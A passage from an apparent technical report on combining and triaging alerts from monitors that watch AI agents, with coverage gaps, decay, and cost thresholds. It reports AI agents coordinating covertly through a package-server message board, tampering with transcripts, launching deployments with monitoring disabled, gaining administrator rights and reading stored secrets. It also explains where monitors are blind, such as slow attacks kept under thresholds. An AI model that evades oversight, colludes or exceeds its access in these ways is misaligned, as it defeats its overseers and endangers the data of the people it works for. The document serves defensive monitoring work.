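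However, a rule that fires all day will also push harmless agents over the threshold, so Canale lowers each alert's weight according to how often its rule fires. In the version that worked best, the weight is w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10), where s is the alert's original score and f is how many times its rule fires per day. If the three rules in the example each fire once a day, their weights fall only from 0.4 to 0.36 and the agent still reaches 0.74. If they each fire 90 times a day, their weights fall to 0.04 and the agent reaches only 0.12.

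The discount is a crude substitute for a likelihood ratio. Since real incidents are rare, a rule that fires 90 times a day must be firing mostly on harmless activity. But the discount also makes it easier to miss attacks that resemble common activity. In one experiment, Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day to the simulated company. Alerts about programs that nobody had run before became common, so the discount reduced their weight, and recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

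Canale also makes the score decay, with a half-life of six hours. If the three alerts from the example, each with a weight of 0.36, arrived 12 hours apart, the score would never exceed 0.44, however many more followed at the same pace. A patient attacker can therefore stay below the threshold indefinitely. A longer half-life is a poor remedy because harmless alerts accumulate too. When Canale lengthened it from 1 hour to 24, false positives rose from about 10 to 120 a day, and recall within a budget of ten a day fell from 56% to 33%. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

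A noisy-OR score is useful for ranking cases but should not be read as a probability. It doesn't include a base rate, and it never falls when a monitor doesn't alert. Canale tested the scores as probabilities using the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The discounted scores got 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. A triager who reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a real incident could be badly wrong.

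### Fusion in a simulated company

Canale's main experiments compare these ways of combining alerts (called *fusion*) on the same data. The simulated company has 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, and its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale injected 26 types of attack, as well as harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to outages. Each method had 12 hours to learn what was normal before scoring began. The figures below are averages over ten simulated 36-hour periods and measure fusion alone, before any language model reads the alerts.

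| Way of combining alerts | Recall within ten false positives a day | False positives a day at the method's own threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adding the scores | 2% | 399 |
| Plain noisy-OR | 10% | 290 |
| Strongest single alert only | 16% | 0.9 |
| Noisy-OR that counts detectors instead of rules | 18% | 78 |
| Noisy-OR with the discount for frequent rules | 49% | 30 |
| Tuned rules without fusion | 52% | 62 |
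| Tuned rules, with discounted noisy-OR | 63% | 11 |
| Tuned rules, with discounted noisy-OR over linked entities | 71% | 19 |

Plain noisy-OR did worse than using only the strongest alert, because combining evidence from noisy rules mostly added noise. Accumulating evidence became worthwhile once rules that fired often were discounted. Requiring support from separate detectors, so that two rules in the same detector no longer counted as confirmation, cut false positives from 290 to 78 a day and lowered overall recall only from 62% to 58%. This directly supports the warning about monitors that repeat each other.

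Fusion accounts for only part of the best results, though. Tuned rules found 52% of the attacks without fusion, which added another 11 to 19 percentage points. *Tuning* here means learning which rules fire on which people and machines during normal activity, then suppressing those combinations, much as a security team maintains a list of exceptions. A team that has never tuned its rules would probably do better to start with that before adding fusion.

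Canale also tested learned combinations on seven simulated periods held out from training. Multiplying likelihood ratios as if the alerts were independent gave a recall of 37% within the budget, compared with 45% for discounted noisy-OR on the same periods. A model trained to weigh the alerts jointly reached 59%. One would expect this pattern if the alerts overlap, though Canale did not isolate the cause.

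Fusion helped most when the evidence was weak and scattered. Canale planted bundles of three weak anomalies, each bundle involving a single person or service, with the anomalies a few hours apart. Discounted noisy-OR detected 70% of the bundles, compared with 25% for fixed patterns of known bad events.

The last row of the table adds links between entities, so an alert about a laptop also passes 40% of its weight to whatever the laptop has been in contact with, such as its owner or a production session. The links helped most on attacks that no single log can show in full. With the same underlying alerts, recall within the budget rose from 62% to 81% on attacks whose traces crossed two or more layers of the company's systems, compared with a rise from 63% to 66% on attacks confined to one layer.

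Canale's design does not pass risk through anything with more than 150 neighbours, because a popular server would otherwise make everyone who uses it look suspicious. This limit makes sense in an ordinary company, but if OpenAI had used the design, it could have treated Artifactory as a hub and missed the only connection between the agents.

The simulator has serious limits. It generates about 35 attacks a day against 200 people, far more than any real company would see, so the share of its alerts that turn out to be real is a poor guide to the share in practice. The best method's recall was 97% on the 16 older attack types but 30% on the ten that Canale wrote after finalizing the rules. Recall for tuned rules without fusion fell about as far, from 85% to 22%, so combining alerts did not make up for rules written with other attacks in mind.

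Results on real logs were poor. Canale ran the methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected while a team of testers simulated break-ins. With a limit of 100 false positives a day, the methods found the testers' activity only once. The records come from a single source and lack the tables that link accounts to people and devices, so most of the information that fusion uses was missing. A company with one log and no reliable inventory would probably get results closer to these than to those in the table.

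### Dempster–Shafer theory and Zadeh's counterexample

Under ordinary probability, a monitor with almost no evidence must still divide a total probability of 1 between "incident" and "harmless". *Dempster–Shafer theory*, also called the theory of belief functions, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. The amounts the source assigns, including the uncommitted part, are called *masses* and add up to 1.

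Suppose one monitor puts 0.6 on "incident" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, while another puts 0.5 on "harmless" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common:

- Incident: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Harmless: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- Uncommitted: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- Contradiction: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

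The rule then discards the contradictory part, usually written κ, and divides the rest by 1 − κ so that it adds up to 1 again. The result is 0.43 for an incident, 0.29 for harmless and 0.29 uncommitted. Someone who sees only these three numbers can't tell that the monitors contradicted each other.

Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1984 how badly this last step can go wrong. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through his case. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as contradiction, so the tumour becomes certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

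The same thing could happen in triage. Suppose one monitor assigns 0.99 to credential theft and 0.01 to a scheduled test, while another assigns 0.99 to sabotage and 0.01 to a scheduled test. Dempster's rule would assign a belief of 1 to a scheduled test, and the triager would close the alert.

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that Zadeh had set up the problem wrongly. R Project's worked example develops this reply. The first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, so they were choosing from different lists. If the model requires only that at least one of them be right, the combined mass on "meningitis or concussion" is 0.98, and the tumour is implausible again. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival set of rules, objects that Haenni solved a modified example without resolving the original. It also points out that he did not address the stranger fact that the actual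 numbers don't matter. If both doctors had given the tumour one in a million, Dempster's rule would still make it certain.

Other replies change how the contradiction is handled. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that Philippe Smets proposed leaving it unassigned because he thought the true answer may be missing from the list. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on a milder version in which each doctor gives the shared diagnosis 0.1. Dempster's rule still makes that diagnosis certain. Yager's rule gives it 0.01 and moves the other 0.99 to "unknown". The rule of Dubois and Prade also gives it 0.01 but puts 0.81 on "one of the two favourites", which keeps more of what the doctors said.

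A more modest defence is that people should use Dempster's rule only after checking κ. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) limits the rule to independent, reliable sources that do not conflict strongly and whose list of possibilities is complete. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* asks how someone who rejects the result because of high conflict should then decide. This question is easier to answer in triage than in a one-off diagnosis, because a triager can investigate.

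The tumour's combined figure of 100% results mainly from the zeros in the example, and Bayes' rule would give the same result with those zeros. If each doctor had moved just 0.001 from their own favourite diagnosis to the other's, the combined figure would have been about 5%. The fact that a real monitor was not designed to detect an explanation does not justify assigning that explanation zero.

For a yes-or-no question and monitors with known error rates, the odds calculation is simpler, and people can check its answer against outcomes. Dempster–Shafer theory is more useful when there are several possible explanations and some monitors provide little evidence about which is correct. Even then, κ should accompany the result, because a high value means that one of the initial checks has probably failed.

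### When two systems give opposite instructions

Some alerting systems also tell people what to do, and two opposite instructions cannot be averaged. Song and Kuchar (2003) formally modeled this kind of conflict in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*. They were concerned that automated alerting systems were multiplying while designers had little guidance on keeping them from contradicting each other. *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. avoidance and mitigation* applies the model to preventing conflicts and limiting their effects.

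One way to prevent a conflict is to restrict what a new system may order. Song's *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems* works out conditions on the manoeuvres of a second conflict-avoidance system for aircraft so that they would not clash with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system airliners already carry. The equivalent for AI agents would be to stop an automatic restart tool from resuming a run that a monitor has paused.

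A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany had shown what can happen without such planning. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, gives a second-by-second account of the last minute.

At 21:34:49 the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its pilots began descending, TCAS instructed them to climb and instructed the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:03 the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people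 on board.

The TCAS instruction deserved more trust than the controller's. TCAS issues complementary advice to the two aircraft, so a crew told to climb can expect that the other crew has been told to descend. By obeying the controller, the Tupolev crew took the path that TCAS had given the Boeing. But they had about half a minute to work this out, at night, while the controller urged them to descend. The international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals that followed them, were incomplete and in places contradictory, which BFU listed among the systemic causes of the accident.

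In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets international flight standards, require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller gives a contrary instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to a TCAS instruction. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' reasoning that TCAS is a "last line of defence" and that following its instruction is the only procedure allowed once it issues one.

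The controller's own monitors also failed. Zurich had a system that warned of approaching conflicts, but its visual warning was unavailable that night because of maintenance. Nothing on the controller's screen indicated this, so the controller could have taken the lack of a visual warning as reassurance. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. BFU recommended that the workstation show when the warning system is unavailable, and that the sound continue until the controller acknowledges it.

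Giving TCAS precedence is justified because it has one narrow task, coordinates its advice between the aircraft, and acts when there is no time to investigate. Many AI monitors would lack this justification. If a company gave monitor A the same authority to halt agents, the monitor would stop about 25 harmless sessions for every real incident. That may be acceptable if a pause lasts a few minutes and loses no work, but it would be hard to defend if each halt destroyed days of training. The company would then do better to reserve automatic precedence for stronger evidence, such as alerts from two monitors that it has shown to be independent.

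## Allowing for what the monitors did not see

The 1.6% estimate for a session that monitor A flags and monitor B does not holds only if B examined the session. On most dashboards, a monitor that examined a session and found nothing looks the same as one that never received it, because neither shows an alert. A triager who cannot tell which happened may still know roughly how much of the traffic B covers, which is enough for an estimate.

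### How much silence is worth

B raises an alert on a real incident only if it sees the activity and also recognises it. The chance of both is coverage × recall, and B is silent the rest of the time. The same reasoning applies to harmless sessions, with the false-positive rate in place of recall:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − coverage × recall) ÷ (1 − coverage × false-positive rate)

B has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. After A's alert the odds are 40 to 999, and B's silence changes them as follows:

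| B's coverage | Likelihood ratio of B's silence | Probability of a real incident |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.40 ÷ 0.99 = 0.40 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.70 ÷ 0.995 = 0.70 | 2.7% |
| 0% | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 3.85% |

The 50% row is an average for a triager who does not know whether B saw this particular session, which is worth finding out. A flags 2,078 sessions, and if B sees half of them, it examines about 1,005 without raising an alert, 16 of which are real incidents. The 1,039 sessions that B never sees contain another 40. If the review queue labels both groups "no alert from B", reviewers cannot tell which sessions B never saw, even though those sessions contain about 70% of the incidents in the two groups combined.

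An alert from B still multiplies the odds by 60 even when B's coverage has gaps, because B can only raise an alert on a session it monitored.

The formula assumes that B is as likely to see a real incident as a harmless session, which can be badly wrong. With 99.9% coverage of 100,000 sessions, B does not see 100 sessions, and the example has exactly 100 real incidents. In the worst case these are the same sessions, and B catches no incidents. If only half the incidents were in the unseen sessions, the probability would be 2.8% if B raises no alert, about the same as with 50% coverage overall. Such overlap is likely when agents try to avoid the monitor or when engineers run the riskiest work in a special environment. The triager therefore needs to know B's coverage of the kind of activity in question.

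*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues more broadly that even 99% coverage is inadequate for agents, because they take hundreds or thousands of actions per task and the gap compounds. A monitor that misses 1% of actions at random will miss at least one action in 95% of 300-action tasks. But if an agent makes ten forbidden requests, such a monitor is extremely unlikely to miss all ten. The argument is much stronger if one unseen action is enough to do the damage, or if the gap is a fixed route that an agent can find and reuse.

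A monitor may raise no alert for reasons other than poor coverage. The Indian Express reports that METR has described several ways a monitor that checks each action can fail. An action may never reach the monitor, which is a gap in coverage. It may also fall outside the monitor's criteria or evade detection, which lowers recall. Recall can be zero for a type of behaviour that nobody thought to include in the criteria, even when coverage is 100%.

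### Where information goes missing

Some workloads have no monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor, and that high coverage in one category can leave important gaps elsewhere. If coding made up 80% of a company's agent activity and nobody monitored the rest, 99.9% coverage of coding would be about 80% coverage overall. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that Anthropic's assessment covers only its "most-used internal platform" and that OpenAI reports monitoring "most" deployment settings. These statements may well be accurate, but they are little help to someone triaging an alert from a less-used platform.

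*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that companies report the monitored fraction for each type of deployment, a figure close to the one the formula needs. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has set a goal of running chain-of-thought monitoring on every workload in which a model can use tools.

Logs can also arrive late. If only half of a log's records usually arrive within ten minutes, a monitor that reads the log has at best 50% coverage of what happened ten minutes ago. The triager can improve coverage by checking again later.

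Other logs never arrive, and it can take months for anyone to notice. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into several smaller ones, one of which lacked a setting it needed to publish audit logs. These logs show customers who changed what in their accounts. According to OpenAI's status page, an unrelated fault also disrupted the monitoring of these logs, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of log events. OpenAI discovered the problem on 19 February 2026 after a customer's report. Engineers fixed it in little over two hours, but 18 types of event were already missing from the logs, including the creation and deletion of API keys, the credentials that programs use to log in.

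A customer who searched those logs in January for new keys could have found none, even if an intruder had just created one. OpenAI later rebuilt part of the record from other data but could not recover the details of who had made each change. It now watches for unexpected drops in each type of event separately, which is sensible because the total may barely change when one type stops completely.

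Companies leave out other records on purpose, to save money. Srikumar and Nguyen note that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical. Network engineers faced the same problem and began logging only a sample of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, for example one in every 1,000. At that rate, a transfer of 5,000 packets has a better than 99% chance of appearing in the log at least once, while an exchange of ten packets has a 1% chance. A triager who finds no trace of a theft in this log therefore has good evidence that no large amount of data was stolen, but almost no evidence that a password wasn't.

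Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than the rest. This is a better use of money than monitoring all agents equally, but the company has to assign the risk levels in advance. An agent rated low-risk when it summarised meeting notes may since have gained access to the payroll system.

Sometimes the record exists but another team has it. Cisco surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff for its *2026 Splunk State of Observability*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it, and 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. Cisco sells monitoring software, so it benefits from such findings, but they fit what happened at OpenAI, where knowledge of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response.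 A triager can ask a colleague for a log, but when agents from two companies interact, half the record may be on a system that the triager has no right to see.

### Patterns across many agents or many days

A monitor may see every action and still miss an incident that appears only when someone puts the actions together. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University's IT faculty, described to The Indian Express what he thinks today's monitoring most often overlooks:

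- persistence spread over a long time, with no single attempt striking enough to raise an alert
- coordination that shows up only in the behaviour of the whole group of agents
- tampering by agents with the records of their own actions
- the use of permitted tools for purposes nobody had in mind

This is one expert's judgement and he gives no rates, but it matches the record fairly well. In the Hugging Face incident alone, agents coordinated, tampered with transcripts and used a package server as a message board.

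As an example of persistence, Arora discusses an OpenAI agent assigned to summarise public data on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. He thinks a monitor should treat a refusal followed by a different attempt as a red flag. On its own, this rule would probably cause many false alarms, because agents often retry failed commands for innocent reasons.

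A longer history makes the signal more useful. Suppose one in ten harmless agents has a request refused on any given day. If the days were independent, fewer than one harmless agent in two million would have requests refused on eight days out of ten. But an agent with a wrong setting can get the same refusal every morning, so the count alone is weak evidence. A reviewer should also check whether the agent keeps repeating the same request or changes its method after each refusal.

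Slow changes can also happen across a whole population of agents. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove the July attack and found that the rate of more serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing prohibited data, had risen sharply. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, so monitoring only that rate would not have revealed the change.

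Many agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote openly about what they were doing, so Arora's claim that none of them looked suspicious individually is too strong for a monitor that reads transcripts. The claim is more plausible for a monitor that sees only single requests to the package server, because agents could post messages there with the same minimal permissions they needed to install software.

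The server as a whole looked far from normal. Wijk and colleagues studied a copy of the part of its cache that held the main message board. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories, of which some 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had shared. On an initial inspection, fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of the server. A daily summary of the cache might therefore have revealed something that a check of each request would have missed.

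One way to look for such patterns is to compare agents with each other. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) compares the documents within a single run and compares each run with the rest of a fleet of 220. It excludes the run under examination from the fleet's average so that an odd run cannot shift the standard it is judged by. The comparison with other runs is useful because comparing documents within a run can pick out one strange document but not a run in which everything is strange.

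Even that comparison fails when many agents change together, because behaviour that hundreds of them share looks normal for the fleet. The remedy is to compare the fleet with its own past, which works only if the problem had not already begun. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May, so a baseline from June would already have included the problem.

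### When the incident causes the gap

With coverage at 0%, the formula treats a missing record as no evidence. This is correct only if records go missing equally often in real incidents and harmless sessions. Suppose A flags a session, and the network log that B should have read is missing. If such logs go missing in 10% of real incidents and 1% of harmless sessions, the missing log has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds of a real incident to 400 to 999, a probability of 29%. A triager who mistook the missing log for a clean result from B would put the probability at 1.6%.

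Agents can create gaps in monitoring deliberately or by accident. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". The agents' traffic caused the outage of OpenAI's package server on 4 July, apparently by accident, so the outage was a sign of what they were doing.

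Evidence can also be stored on a machine that the agents control. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran the message board's server. OpenAI copied the board for investigators on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, but they cannot rule it out.

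Many gaps have innocent causes. OpenAI's customers, for example, lost their audit logs because of a faulty setting, not an intruder. Reviewers can usually learn something by checking how far the gap extends. If every agent on the system lost its logs at the same moment, a storage fault is a good explanation. A gap is more worrying if only one agent's logs are missing and they stop just after it gained administrator rights. A company can measure how often logs go missing in ordinary sessions, but the rate in real incidents is much harder to establish, so the likelihood ratio will usually be a rough judgement.

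### Three Mile Island's indicator light

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. It then failed to close when the pressure fell, and the reactor lost coolant through it for more than two hours. The plant had installed a control-room light for this valve after it stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications.

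The light accurately showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators needed to know the valve's position. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal "not an adequate proxy".

The operators also worried that the system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open. It also criticised their training and procedures. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Several instruments were not designed to track an accident and went off-scale, so the operators lost some of their readings because of the accident itself.

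AI monitoring has similar indicators, and people can misread them in the same way:

| Message | What it may measure | What a reviewer may assume | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Run paused" | The system sent a pause command | The agent has stopped | Look for actions after the pause |
| "Monitor healthy" | The monitoring program is running | The monitor is receiving this agent's records | Send a harmless event that it should flag |
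| "No matching events" | The search finished | Nothing happened | Search for an event that certainly took place |
| "Transcript reviewed" | A model read the transcript | The transcript matches what the agent did | Compare it with a log the agent cannot edit |

An empty search is a trap for language models that triage alerts as well as for people.

### What an alert should state about its own coverage

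Reviewers can avoid much of this confusion if each alert arrives with a short statement of what its monitor could see. It should give:

- the workloads, tools and period that the monitor covered, with any known gaps
- the time of the latest record it received, and how late records usually arrive
- whether the log is complete or a sample, and the sampling rate
- whether the agent could have altered the record
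- which other monitors examined the same session without raising an alert, and which could not see it
- whether anyone compared the session with other agents or with earlier weeks

For the running example, the statement might read: "Monitor A flagged this session at 14:10. Monitor B raised no alert, but it received no network records before 14:05. The agent can edit its transcript but not the network log." A reviewer would then know to give B's lack of an alert very little weight if the suspicious activity took place at 13:50.

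A shared format would make such statements easier to produce. Srikumar and Nguyen propose one for the underlying records, which would list the model called, the tools it used and the data it accessed. They also want the format to specify who may read the records and how long companies keep them. These rules matter because a detailed record of an agent's work can contain a lot of private information about the people it works for.

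Automatic filters between the monitor and the reviewer can discard alerts. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those flagged transcripts get through later filters to a person. If a filter discarded B's alert, the reviewer would see no alert from B even though B had caught the incident. The statement should therefore include discarded alerts.

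Wijk and colleagues give a good example of how to describe incomplete evidence. To find out how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts included a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. They also gave reasons for the gap, including resets of the agents' virtual computers.

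Any team with two separate records of the same activity can use this method. Its weakness is that the sample can only include messages that were still on the board, so the estimate excludes activity that left no message or whose message an agent had deleted.

### A procedure for reviewing partial evidence

Suppose monitor A flags an agent that was refused access to data on a website and then obtained the data another way. The agent may have found a public copy or bypassed the site's access controls. The reviewer can work through the case in three steps.

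1. List the facts that would separate the explanations. A fact that both explanations predict, such as the refusal itself, is not worth much effort.
2. Check whether anyone recorded each of those facts, and who has the record.
3. Write down what remains unknown, and why.

The first two steps might produce a table like this:

| Fact | If the agent found a public copy | If it evaded the controls | Record |
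|---|---|---|---|
| The address it used | A public page | A hidden or internal address | In the request log: an unlisted address |
| The credential it used | None | Somebody else's | None, because the log omits credentials |
| Similar requests by other agents | Few | Possibly many, by the same route | Held by another team |

The address looks suspicious but is not proof, since a public file can have an unlisted address. The reviewer can ask for the other team's log, which could help. The reviewer can't recover the credential from the request log, but the website's owner may have a record of it.

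Even when a record exists, finding the relevant part can take a long time. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data from its recent agent incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Whether to search further depends on how likely the search is to change the decision.

For the third step, the reviewer might write: "The agent reached the data through an unlisted address. We do not know whether it used a credential, because our log omits them. We asked the research team at 15:20 for the other agents' logs. Monitor B did not receive this session." Without the last sentence, a colleague who reads "no alert from B" could take it as reassurance. If the research team later finds 50 agents using the same address, whoever has the case by then will know that other agents used it too, but that it is still unclear whether this agent used a credential.

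## Deciding whether to close, investigate or escalate

A session that monitor A flags and monitor B examines without raising an alert has a 1.6% chance of being a real incident. Whether the triager should close, investigate or escalate it depends on both that probability and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the incident is real. Closing the alert is a mistake only if the incident is real, so the expected cost of closing is p × C(missed incident). Escalating is a mistake only if the activity is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(needless escalation). Escalating is the cheaper choice when p is above this threshold:

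threshold = C(needless escalation) ÷ [C(needless escalation) + C(missed incident)]

Suppose a needless escalation causes a loss of 1 unit, perhaps an hour of an analyst's time, and a missed incident causes a loss of 200. Escalating then has a lower expected loss than closing when the probability of an incident is above 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. At 1.6%, the expected loss is 3.2 units for closing and 0.98 for escalating, so the triager should not close the alert, even though it is 98.4% likely to be harmless.

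In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) illustrates the same reasoning with a bank, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. He also warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. In triage, the cost of a missed incident has to be the extra loss from closing the alert instead of escalating it. If an agent has already published a secret and nobody can take it back, that part of the damage is the same either way and does not belong in the calculation.

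*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a slightly different formula because it counts the reviewer's time as a loss in every escalation, including the justified ones. Its threshold for this example would be 1 ÷ 200. The difference is trivial here, but if a missed incident were only four times as bad as an escalation, its formula would give 25% and the one above 20%.

A cut-off chosen without weighing missed attacks against false alarms can do a lot of harm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested several cut-offs on a public set of labelled network traffic, treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the formula gives a threshold of 9.1%. With one of their two detectors, a 50% cut-off missed 23,693 attacks and a 70% cut-off missed 32,490, while the rule based on the 9.1%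 threshold missed 2,286. That rule produced more false alarms than the 50% cut-off (20,396 compared with 12,959), but the total weighted harm was more than 80% lower. The test involved no analysts. The 9.1% rule also used corrected probabilities, so the lower threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

If nobody sets a threshold, triagers will apply their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models make predictions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, told them how accurate such predictions usually were, and let them act or escalate. One model escalated half the time when the accuracy was 53%, while others did so when it was over 90%. None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because the instructions didn't say how bad a wrong action was compared with an escalation. When the researchers added that a wrong action was four times as bad, Qwen3.5-9B's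 share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%, but it reached 79% when the model also used extended reasoning.

Training can also build in a threshold that nobody intended, even when the reward looks cautious. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alarm and took away 1 for closing an alert about a real attack. Sending a real attack to review earned half a point, and sending a false alarm to review earned nothing. Closing a real attack therefore scored 1.5 points less than reviewing it, while reviewing a false alarm scored 1 point less than closing it. With these rewards, closing earns more on average than review whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%.

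### "Probably benign" and "safe to close"

"Probably benign" describes how likely an incident is. Whether an alert is safe to close also depends on what would happen if the triager were wrong, so a reviewer who correctly writes "probably benign" on the 1.6% alert has not yet justified closing it.

Breast radiologists have a formal category for this situation. They label a finding "probably benign" when the chance of cancer is 2% or less, and book further scans instead of discharging the patient. Lee, Talati and colleagues explain in *BI-RADS 3* (2018) that the patient usually returns at 6, 12 and 24 months. Radiologists may use the label only after a full diagnostic work-up and never to put off a decision about a suspicious finding, but those who are unsure what to do often overuse it.

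The label is safe only if the follow-up happens. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which 83% of patients came to the six-month scan but only 54% came to the 24-month scan. An alert that someone leaves open "to keep an eye on" needs a named person and a time for the next review, or it will in effect be closed.

Outcome records can also justify changing the follow-up. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports large datasets in which doctors found cancer in only about 0.2% of these patients at six months and 0.39% at two years, close to the ordinary rate. Several screening programmes now allow the first follow-up to wait a year. A wait this long suits findings that change slowly, but an AI agent can do damage within minutes, so a triager usually has to gather more evidence immediately.

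### Counting the base rate once

The threshold is compared with the probability of an incident given the evidence, which already includes the base rate. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) also includes the base rate in the threshold, counting it twice. With an incident rate of 1%, and a miss costing ten times as much as a false alarm, its formula gives a threshold of 91%, while the standard formula gives 9%. In the running example, it would set the threshold at 83%, so the triager would close even a session that both monitors had flagged, which has a 71% chance of being a real incident.

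That formula would be correct for a score calculated as if half of all cases were incidents. Many monitors produce such scores because developers train them on about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. Elkan shows how to convert them to the real base rate. A score of 80% from a balanced training set means odds of 4 to 1. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds become 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. That is just below the 0.5% threshold, but a triager who took the 80% literally would escalate at once.

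### When to check first

Investigation is a third option. Suppose the triager can run a check that costs 0.1 units, flags 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags 10% of harmless sessions. The triager will escalate if the check flags the session and close the alert if it does not. The expected cost has three parts:

- 0.1 for the check
- 0.984 × 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10 for needless escalations
- 0.016 × 0.1 × 200 ≈ 0.32 for incidents that the check misses

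Checking first has a total expected loss of 0.52 units, compared with 0.98 for escalating at once and 3.2 for closing, so the triager should check first. The *value of information* is the amount by which a check's result reduces the expected loss of the decision, before counting the loss from running the check. Here it is about 0.57 units, so the check would be worth running if it added less than that to the expected loss.

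The check is useful because its result can change the decision. If it flags the session, the probability of a real incident rises to 13%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.18%, below the escalation threshold. A check that caught only 60% of real incidents would be useless here, because even a clean result would leave the probability at 0.7% and the triager would still have to escalate.

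Doctors use the same logic to decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. For the check above, the thresholds are 0.11% and 3.8%, so an alert at 0.3% warrants a check but not an escalation.

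These figures assume that nothing gets worse while the check runs. If a real incident does d units of extra damage in that time, checking first adds 0.016 × d to the expected loss. If d exceeds about 29 units, the triager should escalate immediately. The extra damage can be considerable. For example, agents read 956 stored secrets while OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July.

A program can do a check much faster than that. AIDA, a language-model system that Tsegai and colleagues built to investigate alerts, took 12.7 seconds and about $0.11 per alert. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were benign. The other 0.7% were attacks, which is above the 0.5% threshold, but attacks were far more common in the test than in the running example. In one subset, they made up 54 of the 300 alerts. If only 1.6% of alerts were attacks and AIDA made errors at the same rates, attacks would be about 0.05% of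 the alerts it closed. Some of those closures could still be too risky, because the threshold applies to each alert rather than to the average.

### When to stop looking

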